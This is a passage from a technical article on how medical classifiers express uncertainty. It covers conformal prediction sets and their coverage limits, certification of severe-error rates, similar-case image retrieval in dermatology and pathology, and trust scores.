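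A hospital's calibration cases may also be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 cases, its actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 by about one. With eight cases or fewer, the rule has to list every diagnosis for every patient to guarantee 90% coverage. With nine, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, and about one hospital in seven would have an actual coverage below 80%, although the average over all hospitals would still be 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for calibration sets of any size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small. It recommends large calibration sets and coverage guarantees that apply to the particular set in use.

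Coverage can also be uneven between diseases. Basal cell carcinomas make up about 5% of Tschandl and colleagues' skin images. In a clinic with the same proportion, prediction sets could omit the right answer for every patient with a basal cell carcinoma, include it for 95% of everyone else, and still reach 90% coverage overall. The same can happen to an age group or to people with a particular skin tone.

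Distribution shift violates the exchangeability assumption, so coverage is no longer guaranteed. For example, if 10% of lesions are melanomas and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 54% of melanomas and 94% of other lesions, coverage is 90%. In a referral clinic where half the lesions are melanomas, the same sets would have a coverage of 74%. Some corrections give more weight to certain calibration cases, but they require knowledge of how the two populations differ. Others adjust the threshold after recent misses, which in medicine means waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

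The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on local patients. The coverage guarantee can still hold when the training data came from elsewhere, since only the calibration cases have to resemble the new ones. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease using one collection of retinal photographs, then recalibrated it on 1,464 cases from another. Coverage ranged from 93.5% to 96.7% across the methods they compared, close to the 95% target. But the sets listed at least 3.3 of the five possible grades on average, so they ruled out very little.

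### A separate threshold for each disease

Class-wise conformal prediction addresses the uneven coverage. The developer calculates a separate threshold for each diagnosis, such as melanoma or naevus, from the calibration cases with that diagnosis, and tests each diagnosis against its own threshold. The coverage guarantee then holds within each disease. Group-wise versions do something similar for patient groups the developer names in advance, such as people over 60.

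Both need more data, because each disease or group needs enough calibration cases. They can also lengthen the lists. Suppose a model gives one true melanoma in ten a probability below 0.08. Covering 90% of melanomas then means listing melanoma for everyone whose probability is at least 0.08, and many of those people will have ordinary moles. In Li and Yu's comparison on skin images with eight possible diagnoses, a standard method listed 4.6 diagnoses on average and its category-by-category version listed 5.7, with almost the same overall coverage. The difference was much smaller for chest X-rays (1.01 and 1.04 out of four labels), where the classifier was more accurate.

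### How long are the lists?

Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, reported seemingly strong evidence for prediction sets. They tested models that classify breast and lung cancers from tissue slides, gene activity or both, with 1,000 calibration cases for each cancer and a coverage target of 90%. When the model's top answer was wrong, the set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. They call this the rescue rate and describe the sets as a "meaningful safety net".

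However, the sets were large for tasks with only three or four possible answers. In the table, LOH is a genetic marker that a laboratory reports as high, low or equivocal. The last column gives the estimated rescue rate if the model kept its top answer and filled the rest of each set at random.

| Task | Possible answers | Average set size | Accuracy of top answer | Coverage | Rescue rate | Rescue rate by chance |
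|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, LOH | 3 | 1.99 | 59.6% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 49% |
| Breast, subtype | 4 | 2.00 | 64.1% | 90.2% | 72.6% | 33% |
| Lung, biopsy site | 3 | 2.55 | 45.6% | 93.1% | 87.3% | 78% |
| Lung, tumour site | 3 | 2.51 | 44.4% | 91.5% | 84.8% | 75% |

The sets did much better than chance for the breast cancers. The rescue rate was highest for the lung cancers, but mostly because the sets included nearly every possible answer. Fewer than 4% of the lung sets contained only one answer. The two lung tasks also included identifying which part of the lung a sample came from, which is not a diagnosis. The estimates of chance are probably a little low, because sets tend to be larger for the cases a model gets wrong.

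The rescue rate also depends on how bad the model is. A set that contains the truth does so either because the top answer was right or because the set rescued a wrong one, so

rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

This formula reproduces all four rates in the table. A model with 89% accuracy and 90% coverage would have a rescue rate of only 9%, although it would be far more useful than any of these models. The 79.7% comes mostly from applying a 90% coverage target to models that were right about half the time.

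A prediction set can still help a doctor, as one of Hu and colleagues' patients shows. The model gave a probability of 0.368 to the wrong breast cancer subtype and 0.364 to the true one. The wrong subtype would have suggested that the patient was eligible for a particular drug. The set contained three of the four subtypes, which clearly indicated that she needed more tests. But a doctor who saw the two probabilities side by side would also have noticed that they were nearly equal.

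*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the prediction sets from three conformal methods with labels several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. Raising the coverage target makes the sets larger. With Hirsch and Goldberger's own method, going from 90% to 95% coverage increased the average set size from 2.3 to 2.8 organs, out of 11 in abdominal scans.

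### Two names and no order

A doctor with a list of two diagnoses still has to choose what to do. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined. A doctor who has a calibrated probability, and no information beyond what the model has, can work out which action has the lowest expected loss. A set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the doctor can't do an equivalent calculation with it.

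They describe several ways people might use a prediction set. A doctor might settle on a diagnosis first and check whether it is on the list. She might consider only the listed diagnoses and treat them as equally likely, which would put the man's chance of melanoma at 50%. Or she might start from how common each disease is. Tschandl and colleagues' collection has six naevi for every melanoma, so dividing the 90% in that proportion would put his chance of melanoma at about 13%. Dividing the 90% this way is an easy mistake, but it misreads the guarantee, which does not apply to one patient's set. The list is the same in all three cases. A doctor who already knew exactly how images relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from it.

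One cautious way to use a prediction set is to treat every listed diagnosis as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a decision maker should do this if they want the best guaranteed outcome and know only the set and its coverage. Two dermatologists specified the losses below for Li and Yu's study.

| True diagnosis | Routine follow-up | Referral | Biopsy | Urgent pathway |
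|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Naevus | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Worst of the two | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

For the man, the cautious choice is a biopsy. A second patient has probabilities of 0.22 for melanoma and 0.78 for naevus. Both diagnoses pass the threshold, so she gets the same set as the man, and the cautious rule again chooses biopsy. But if her probabilities are calibrated, referral has a lower expected loss (1.66, compared with 2.56 for biopsy). The cautious rule misses this because it chooses an action from the set alone, ignoring how likely each diagnosis is.

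Hullman and colleagues accept that caution may be reasonable in medicine. They concede that people rarely make ideal use of probabilities either, and that a list might help by prompting a doctor to consider more possibilities. Their objection still applies to a doctor who wants the best result on average. It is stronger when she has information the model wasn't given, such as that the spot has grown, because the coverage guarantee doesn't account for it.

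Another approach is to change what goes into the set. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) favours sets whose members call for similar actions. A list of two cancers that both need urgent treatment is easier to act on than one containing a melanoma and a mole. In the paper's dermatology case study, the sets follow the groupings that clinicians already use for skin diseases. More recent methods, such as Wang and Dobriban's (2026), choose the set and the action together. This makes the choice precise, but it gives the doctor a recommendation, which they may rely on too much.

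### Penalising harmful actions

Li and Yu built on Wang and Dobriban's method because coverage does not prevent dangerous decisions. A set can include melanoma while the action attached to it is routine follow-up. They asked clinicians to specify in advance which diagnoses are severe and which actions would be harmful for them. For skin lesions, the severe diagnoses are melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and the harmful action is routine follow-up. For each image, the program goes through every possible set and picks the one with the lowest value of

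worst-case cost of the action − β × (probability of the set) + γ × (probability of a severe disease).

The last term applies only if the action is harmful. A higher β favours longer lists, and a higher γ favours sets that lead to safe actions. The measure of success is the severe-error rate, the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action.

On chest X-rays, the penalty and the new selection procedure together cut this rate from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average cost of decisions tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, and the average list grew from 1.0 to 1.7 of the four labels. On skin images, the rate fell from 1.84% to 0.66%, but the lists averaged 6.2 of the eight diagnoses. A simpler rule that always took a safe action made no severe errors on skin images and had a lower average cost (1.25, compared with 1.53). Its average cost was also lower on the retinal photographs. The dermatologists' figures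 may understate the burden of never sending anyone to routine follow-up, since Li and Yu's model has no limit on clinic capacity. By Li and Yu's own measures, though, the full method improved on the simple rule only for the X-rays.

### Fifty-nine cases without an error

Li and Yu also tested whether their data could support a general claim about severe errors. At a limit of 5%, the data supported the claim for X-rays, for skin lesions overall, and for melanoma separately, but not for squamous cell carcinoma or the retinal photographs. At a limit of 1%, the data didn't support the claim for any group tested.

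The main obstacle was the number of severe cases. If the true severe-error rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* severe cases is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. So a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% needs at least 59 severe cases if there are no errors, and more if there are any. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299.

Testing many candidate rules also raises it, because some will look perfect by luck. Li and Yu compared 2,394 versions of their rule on the X-rays, so each version had to meet a much stricter standard.

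| Severe cases needed, with no errors | 5% limit | 1% limit | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, one test | 59 | 299 | |
| Chest X-rays | 242 | 1,233 | 366 |
| Skin lesions | 199 | 1,015 | 344 |
| Retinal photographs | 180 | 918 | 65 |

For squamous cell carcinoma, the method made no errors in 42 cases, but after the correction the true error rate could have been as high as 21.6%. Even with a single test, 42 cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 7%. A hospital that wants assurance about a rare cancer may need years of cases, or data from other hospitals with similar patients. The skin-lesion rule that passed at 5% also had γ set to zero, so the penalty for harmful actions played no part in its certification.

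These results come from previously collected images and modelled decisions, and no clinician made any of the choices. A certificate also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, so the hospital would have to repeat the certification if that mix changed.

### Experiments with people

Few experiments have compared how clinicians diagnose patients with and without prediction sets. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers that applied the method to clinical problems, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. Lu and colleagues interviewed clinicians in 2022. According to Hullman and colleagues, the clinicians saw two uses for the sets: ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and identifying patients who should stay in hospital. Interviews can't show whether the sets would improve those decisions.

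Hullman and colleagues review experiments in which people labeled non-medical images. Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets with a plain list of the model's top answers and their probabilities. The sets helped most on images unlike the training data, where the advantage was only four percentage points. Some participants chose an answer and then checked the list, while others used it to narrow down the options before looking closely. Hullman and colleagues describe the effects across this research as relatively small.

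It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a clinic. Forcing people to choose from the set can help when there are a thousand possible labels and most people don't know them all, but a dermatologist choosing among seven diagnoses has less to gain. With 90% coverage, the set omits the true diagnosis for about ten lesions in every 100. If she would have diagnosed six of those ten correctly by herself, a rule that confines her to the set would make her get all six wrong. Without such a rule, the result depends on how often she rejects a set that omits the true diagnosis.

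## How similar past cases are found and shown

Similar-case retrieval shows the doctor photographs of other patients' lesions with their diagnoses, whereas a prediction set lists possible diagnoses. For images, engineers call this content-based image retrieval because the program searches by what a picture shows rather than by the words attached to it.

### From one photograph to five

Most of the work happens before the patient arrives.

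1. A hospital or company assembles a reference collection in which every case has a diagnosis, ideally a confirmed one such as a pathology result.
2. A neural network converts each case into an embedding, and the program stores it with the image and the diagnosis.
3. When the doctor photographs a new lesion, the same network converts that photograph too.
4. The program measures how far the new embedding lies from every stored one.
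5. It sorts the cases by distance and displays the *k* nearest, where *k* is a number the designer picks, such as five.

Similar-case retrieval predates the neural networks now used for it. In *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009) built a search engine on 24,804 dermatoscopic images with known pathology, which compared images by their low-level features. Modern systems usually compare embeddings taken from inside a trained network. In a classifier, the embedding can be the input to the last layer, which computes the logits.

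Two measures of distance are common. If *q* is the new embedding and *r* a stored one,

cosine similarity = Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (√Σ*q*ᵢ² × √Σ*r*ᵢ²)

Euclidean distance = √Σ(*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, and a value of 1 means the directions are the same. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them, and a value of 0 means the embeddings are identical. The choice of measure can change which case ranks first. In an example where each embedding has only two numbers, the new lesion is at (3, 4), stored case X is at (6, 8) and stored case Y is at (4, 3). X ranks first by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.96), but Y ranks first by Euclidean distance (about 1.4 versus 5). If the program first rescales every embedding to length one, the two measures always give the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

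A similarity score is not a probability. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) found that the cosine similarity between skin images averaged 0.667 for pairs with the same diagnosis and 0.601 for pairs with different diagnoses. A doctor who saw "similarity 64%" under a photograph would learn almost nothing about whether the two lesions are the same disease.

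### Slides, scans and records

A scanned pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. The program therefore cuts it into small patches and computes an embedding for each. In *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives*, Liu, Wally and colleagues (2026) take a weighted average of these embeddings, so that each slide is represented by a single list of numbers whatever its size. A small network learns the weights from slides with known diagnoses, so patches that support the diagnosis can count for more than ordinary tissue. Other systems keep a selection of patches and compare slides patch by patch. This preserves local detail and can show the pathologist which regions match, but the selection may leave out the region that matters for the diagnosis.

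A radiologist may have to tell the program which part of a chest scan to examine. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, readers marked a region with an abnormal pattern, and the program searched a database of 79 interstitial lung diseases, which inflame or scar the lung tissue, for similar cases. The readers could then narrow the results by clinical information such as whether the patient smoked.

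Blood results are already a list of numbers, but the program has to rescale them before measuring distance. Suppose one patient has a potassium of 4.0 and a platelet count of 250, and another has 6.5 and 280. The potassium difference could be life-threatening and the platelet difference is trivial, yet the raw platelet counts differ by 30 and the potassium values by only 2.5. Dividing each value by its usual spread among patients corrects this. A language model can produce the embedding for written notes.

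Establishing which patients are similar is harder, but developers need to know this to train or test a search. PMC-Patients, a collection of patient descriptions from published case reports, links two patients whenever one report cites the other. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, found that a report of a pituitary tumour was linked to a report of testicular cancer because both described using ChatGPT to write case reports. They had language models read the case descriptions and captions to find matching images, and found a match in only 39.7% of the linked pairs of cases.

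### Three naevi or five melanomas

The classifier has classified the man's lesion as a melanoma, with a score of 0.55. Suppose the program ranks the stored images by similarity to his photograph, and three of the five most similar are naevi.

| Similarity rank | Diagnosis | Unrestricted display | Label-restricted display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naevus | shown | |
| 2 | Melanoma | shown | shown |
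| 3 | Naevus | shown | |
| 4 | Naevus | shown | |
| 5 | Melanoma | shown | shown |
| 9 | Melanoma | | shown |
| 14 | Melanoma | | shown |
| 22 | Melanoma | | shown |

Unrestricted retrieval shows the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis. If the model predicts melanoma and three of the retrieved cases are moles, the doctor has a reason to look again. Label-restricted retrieval uses the same network, embeddings and distances but first discards every case without the predicted diagnosis, so the doctor would see five melanomas instead.

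Label-restricted retrieval shows only cases that carry the predicted label, so it can't contradict the AI's prediction. If the classifier had wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma, the screen would have shown five basal cell carcinomas. The doctor's only clue to the error would be that the images look unlike her patient's lesion, and they would not help her work out what else it might be. Label restriction can help a doctor who has rarely seen the predicted disease and wants several examples of it.

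An unrestricted display can also mislead because its mix of diagnoses depends on the mix in the collection. In the Vienna and Queensland collection, about two-thirds of the images are naevi and one in nine is a melanoma. Five images drawn at random would include about three naevi on average, and would include two or more melanomas only about one time in ten. The search returned two melanomas among its five images, which is evidence for melanoma, but a doctor who treats the screen as a majority vote would conclude the opposite. Printing the collection's own mix beside the five images would help her avoid this mistake.

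Standard tests of retrieval can favour label restriction because they usually report precision, the share of retrieved cases with the same true diagnosis as the new case. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the man has a 0.55 chance of melanoma and a 0.30 chance of a naevus. The expected precision is then 0.55 × 2/5 + 0.30 × 3/5 = 0.40 for the unrestricted display and 0.55 for the label-restricted display. The restricted display has higher precision on average because it does better when the classifier is right, but its precision is zero whenever the classifier is wrong.

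One version of Liu and colleagues' system keeps only slides whose predicted diagnosis matches the prediction for the new slide. On a breast tissue task with seven categories, this filter raised average precision from 41.4% to 44.0%, which they count as an improvement. When they also let the archive grow during the test, precision for the first five slides retrieved was 46.8%. This means that on average fewer than half of the five had the new slide's true category, although all of them had its predicted category. They do not report how pathologists responded to such a display.

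### A vote among sixteen neighbours

In the 2018 dermatoscopy study, Tschandl and colleagues asked whether the retrieved images contained as much diagnostic information as the classifier's own answer. They trained a network separately on each of three image collections and tested it on images not used in training. For each test image, the program retrieved the training images with the most similar embeddings (2,048 numbers each, compared by cosine similarity) and counted their diagnoses as votes, so four melanomas out of five gave a melanoma probability of 0.8. The table compares how well a vote among 16 images and the same network's softmax output separate malignant from benign lesions, as measured by AUC.

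| Collection | Images | Diagnoses | AUC, vote | AUC, softmax | Accuracy, vote | Accuracy, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching atlas | 888 | 3 | 0.842 | 0.830 | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| 2017 competition | 2,750 | 3 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| One skin cancer centre | 16,691 | 8 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 62.4% | 64.5% |

None of the differences in AUC was statistically significant, but this does not show that the methods are equal, particularly for the atlas, where the 95% confidence interval for the vote ran from 0.776 to 0.908. With only two retrieved images, the AUC on the largest collection fell to 0.791, and using more than 16 did not consistently improve accuracy. A screen with two or three neighbours therefore leaves out some of what the search found, although a doctor may not have time to study 16.

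In this exploratory study, a program counted the votes. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that a person who could pick out the most relevant images would do better, but testing this would require a study with clinicians. The company that funded the work employed two of the study's four authors and offered doctors an educational image-search tool, which the experiments did not use.

### Diagnoses the classifier never learned

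The most interesting result came from using a network on images from a different collection than the one it was trained on. The first two collections contain only melanomas, naevi and benign keratoses. The skin cancer centre's images also include five other categories, including basal cell carcinoma. A network trained on only three diagnoses has no output for basal cell carcinoma, so its softmax prediction for one is always wrong.

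Tschandl and colleagues scored this test by mean average precision. For each diagnosis, they ranked the test images by the probability or share of votes each received for that diagnosis and measured how near the top the true cases came. They averaged the scores over the eight diagnoses. A perfect ranking would score 1. These are the results with 32 retrieved images.

| Network trained on | Softmax | Neighbours from its own training collection | Neighbours from the skin cancer centre |
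|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching atlas (3 diagnoses) | 0.184 | 0.177 | 0.368 |
| 2017 competition (3 diagnoses) | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.403 |
| Skin cancer centre (8 diagnoses) | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.568 |

Retrieval can handle a diagnosis the network was not trained on because the disease names are stored in the reference collection, not in the network. A network trained to tell melanomas from moles has to respond to colours, edges and textures. Basal cell carcinomas have these features too, so the network can also produce embeddings for them, and these tend to be similar to one another. Once a hospital has stored some basal cell carcinomas with their diagnosis, the search can find them, so adding a disease requires some labelled cases but no retraining.

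The table also shows that the retrieval method alone did not raise scores above the softmax level when the neighbours came from the network's own three-diagnosis collection. Scores doubled only when the program could search thousands of labelled images from the same centre as the test patients. The softmax output was produced without those labels, and a network retrained on them reached 0.598. Retrieval is therefore a substitute for retraining when a hospital lacks the engineers or legal permission to retrain, but it recovers only part of the benefit.

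### How often the neighbours share the diagnosis

Newer networks have improved the search, but results still depend heavily on how fine the distinctions are. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) searched slides covering 117 cancer subtypes in 23 organs, using networks not trained for the task. They scored a vote among the five nearest slides by F1, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of true cases found. An older network reached 27%, and the best of the large networks trained on pathology images reached 42%.

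Liu and colleagues trained part of their system for each task. When the task was to separate lymph nodes with and without tumour, 89.9% of the five nearest slides were in the right category. The figure was 71.0% for breast tissue in three broad categories and 46.8% for the same tissue in seven. Chance would give 14% if the seven categories were equally common, so the search found a good deal of relevant information. But pathologists are more likely to want help distinguishing among the seven categories than telling tumour from normal tissue.

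Images can also look alike without sharing a diagnosis. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* reports a visual similarity score of 4.37 out of 5 between 70 chest scans and their five nearest neighbours. A second test, with a different database and 25 scans, measured how many neighbours agreed on whether the patient had an interstitial lung disease. For patients who had one, 94% of the neighbours agreed, compared with 64% for patients with other lung diseases. One reason is that different diseases can look similar on a scan. *AI co-pilot* gives the example of ground-glass opacities, hazy patches on a chest scan that occur in various diseases.

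### Alike in the wrong respect

Two photographs can be similar in many ways, and a distance combines all of them into one number. If someone has drawn on the man's back with a surgical pen, the nearest images may be of other lesions with pen marks. If doctors mostly marked lesions they were about to remove, many of those images will show melanomas, whether or not the man's lesion is one.

A similar effect occurs in pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently and these differences leave traces in the embedding. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, a 2025 paper, used an index that compares how strongly the 50 nearest neighbours share a cancer type with how strongly they share a medical centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, meaning that cancer type mattered more than medical centre. If one hospital contributed mostly cancers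 to a collection, a benign sample from that hospital could retrieve mostly cancers.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) traces the problem to training. These networks learn recurring patterns from unlabelled images, and a scanner's colour cast recurs as reliably as a tumour's shape. The paper compared 20 models on three benchmarks and found that they ranked similarly on each, with a correlation of about 0.90. Published rankings are therefore of some use to a hospital, whereas rankings of calibration methods on familiar images were almost useless. Further training may reduce the effect, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries this on ten models.

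Differences between sources can also inflate test results. *nnFoundation* (2026) notes that in an existing retrieval benchmark, the tumour-free scans came from a different dataset than the scans with tumours. A network could score well there by recognising the dataset. The paper adds breast images and avoids this problem by taking those with and without tumours from the same source.

Even with perfect images, no single measure of similarity would suit every question. Kobayashi, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Sketch-based Medical Image Retrieval*, point out that a clinician may want the same finding in a different place, or a different finding in the same place. Their system lets the user draw a tumour on a template scan and search for images that match. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) describes a system that lets the radiologist name the structure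 or disease that should match. For searches by anatomical structure, the first result was correct in 83.9% of CT searches and 71.5% of chest X-ray searches on data from outside sources.

### What the collection lacks

A search always returns *k* cases, however far away they are. If the man had a rare skin tumour that the collection doesn't contain, the screen would still show five lesions, each labelled with a definite diagnosis. If the collection held only two examples, they could never be a majority of the five. The centre's dataset in the 2018 study left out every diagnosis with fewer than 150 images, so a search could not find any of those diseases. Tschandl and colleagues hoped that doctors would notice when the retrieved images looked nothing like the patient's and would discount the system's results. A program could also warn them when the nearest case is unusually distant, and some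 models compute a confidence score from such distances.

Rare cases are hard to find even when an archive contains them. Kobayashi and colleagues call them isolated samples, because their unusual features place them far from all other cases, including each other. Yet doctors need precedents more for rare cases than for common moles. Shmueli and colleagues turned to published case reports because any single hospital's archive has few comparable rare cases. Their dataset contains 86,144 matched pairs of images from 56,013 reports. In an example they chose as an illustration, a network searching with a scan of an aneurysm in the artery to the spleen ranked the one matching image 29th among 7,844. After further training on the matched pairs, the network ranked it first. But authors often publish a case because it is atypical, so a collection of reports may be a poor guide to how a common disease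 usually looks.

Wrong labels do more damage in retrieval than in training. One mislabelled image among 10,000 barely affects a classifier, but on a screen showing five images it is a fifth of the evidence. If 5% of a collection's labels are wrong, and the errors are spread at random, 23% of such screens will contain at least one. Errors are likely because confirming labels is expensive. Some of the skin cancer centre's retrievable images were labelled from an expert's opinion alone, without pathology. Labels that software extracts from radiology reports can differ from what an individual image shows. Liu and colleagues store the system's own predictions as labels, including for each new slide added to the archive, so an early mistake can influence later searches.

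Privacy limits how far a hospital can fill these gaps with other institutions' cases. A company can sell a classifier without sharing the training images, but a retrieval tool has to show the images it retrieves. Removing a patient's name may not be enough to hide their identity if they have a tattoo beside the lesion or one of the few known cases of a disease. A hospital can avoid sharing images by running a network developed elsewhere on its own archive, but that archive will be smaller and contain fewer rare diseases.

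### Steering the search

The pathology tool in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* lets users correct the measure of similarity themselves. Its Google developers called it SMILY, for "Similar Medical Images Like Yours". Its network had learned from general images and made no diagnoses, and it turned each tissue image into 128 numbers. Pathologists could refine the results in three ways:

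- By region: the pathologist crops the image to one gland, say, and the program searches with the crop alone.
- By example: she selects results that show what she wants, and the program averages their embeddings and searches with the average.
- By concept: she moves a slider marked with a feature, such as "fused glands", to get more or less of it.

The slider works because a direction in the embedding can correspond to a visible feature. The developers had pathologists label images with and without fused glands, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The direction at right angles to this boundary, *v*, points towards more fusion. Moving the slider to 0.5 replaces the patient's embedding *q* with *q* + 0.5*v*, and the program finds the neighbours of the new point. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one from the full set. In a blind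 comparison, pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results. The sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4, cropping from 2.8 to 5.3, and choosing examples from 2.8 to 4.6.

Twelve pathologists then graded six prostate images on which experts had previously disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a plain ranked list of similar images. They rated the cases they found with SMILY as more useful for the diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the effort required as lower (2.8 against 3.3). The interface had no significant effect on accuracy, but each condition had only 36 readings, so the study could have missed a real benefit or harm. The developers say detecting subtle differences would need a full clinical trial.

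The pathologists asked for the most similar images from *different* diagnoses, to make sure they had not overlooked one. "I have a hypothesis, but I always want that safety net", one said. SMILY therefore lets users group the results by the diagnoses they want to compare. For the man with the spot, that could mean his nearest melanomas in one row and his nearest naevi in another. Such a display would show examples of both the predicted disease and the main alternative. But it would hide how many of each were nearby, so the doctor would have to judge by looking at the images.

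The same tools could also remove this safeguard. Fused glands help to distinguish grade 4 prostate cancer from grade 3, so a pathologist who already suspects grade 4 can raise the slider for fused glands until most of the results are grade 4. The display would then be close to a label-restricted one. Some participants took a growing number of matching results as reassurance. The developers found no sign of worse decisions, but they name this confirmation bias as a risk and suggest that the software could point out searches the user has not tried.

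### Do the neighbours explain the prediction?

An ordinary classifier doesn't use the stored cases to make its prediction, so if the hospital deleted all five of the man's neighbours, his score would still be 0.55. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, distinguish methods that analyse a finished model from models whose workings can be inspected directly. Adding neighbours to an ordinary classifier falls in the first group. Predicting by a vote among the neighbours would fall in the second, because removing one could change the answer. Prototype networks would too, because they compute their predictions by comparison with stored examples.

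Tschandl and colleagues make a stronger claim, that similar images reveal the knowledge behind a network's decision. This is partly true when the embedding comes from the classifier itself. The last layer receives only the embedding, so two lesions with identical embeddings must get identical scores. The neighbours therefore show which lesions the network hardly distinguishes from the man's. In their study the neighbours were also training images, so they had helped shape the network, but no calculation shows how much any one of them contributed to the 0.55. Even a perfect cosine match can get a different score, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but the second would usually produce more extreme probabilities.

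If a separate network supplies the embedding, as in SMILY, the neighbours don't show how a classifier reached its answer, but they may be better evidence about the patient because they don't depend on the classifier. When a pen mark causes a classifier error, the classifier's own embedding will probably retrieve other lesions with pen marks, which will seem to the doctor to confirm the error. A second network might match on the lesion instead. A designer therefore has to choose whether the neighbours should reflect the model or help check it. Both kinds of neighbour lose much of their value if only cases with the predicted label are shown, since the doctor would see five melanomas whether the classifier's score was 0.55 or 0.99.

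## Models that take their answer or their confidence from stored cases

As well as displaying the cases nearest to the man's lesion, a program can compare their diagnoses with the classifier's answer to estimate uncertainty. Developers can also build a model that computes the diagnosis itself from stored cases.

### Naevus at 3.0, melanoma at 4.0

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a measure called the trust score. It works with any finished classifier, as long as the program has a collection of labelled cases:

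1. Within each diagnosis, discard the stored cases that have few others near them, since these may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case with the predicted diagnosis.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining case with any other diagnosis.
4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

trust score = distance to the nearest other diagnosis / distance to the predicted diagnosis

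The classifier predicted melanoma for the man with the spot. Suppose the nearest stored melanoma is at a distance of 4.0 from his case and the nearest naevus is at 3.0, with all other cases further away. His trust score, which is a ratio of distances and not a probability, is 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. A score below 1 means that the nearest case has a different diagnosis from the predicted one, so 0.75 is a reason to doubt the melanoma prediction. If the classifier had predicted naevus, the score would have been 4.0/3.0 = 1.33.

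Jiang and colleagues proved that a low enough score very probably means the classifier has not chosen the most likely diagnosis for that input. The proof requires a large collection and assumes that whenever the distance to one diagnosis is less than 1 − γ times the distance to another, the closer diagnosis is also the more probable. The man's ratio is 0.75, so the theorem can apply to him only if γ is below 0.25, and a hospital can't easily find out what γ is for its photographs. The theorem also covers only failures to choose the most probable diagnosis. If two diseases look the same, even the most probable diagnosis will often be wrong, and a high trust score doesn't rule that out.

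The trust score also depends on the mix of diagnoses in the collection. Tschandl and colleagues' collection has six naevi for every melanoma, so in a region where the two were mixed at random, the nearest case would be a naevus about six times in seven. The trust score there would usually be lower for a prediction of melanoma than for one of naevus. That may suit a clinic with the same proportions, but it gives little protection against mistaking a melanoma for a naevus and sending the patient home with cancer.

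### Better on short lists of numbers than on images

Jiang and colleagues found that, on five small benchmark datasets with three kinds of classifier, the trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence score at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image collections it gave little or no improvement, and they describe the outcome on the collection with 100 categories as "essentially a negative result".

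A likely reason is that, for the images, Jiang and colleagues measured distances between values taken from the last layers of the classifier itself. Which of these layers they used made little difference. Training has already placed cases with the same label close together in those layers, so the distances tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes. With a dozen blood results, the program can measure distances between the results themselves, which gives a more independent check. The trust score therefore looks more promising for a risk model based on laboratory values than for the man's photograph.

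### Fifteen neighbours in three layers

A neural network processes an image in layers, each converting the previous layer's numbers into new ones. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbours at every layer instead of only near the end. If the early layers place a lesion among moles and only the last one places it among melanomas, the training data only weakly support a prediction of melanoma.

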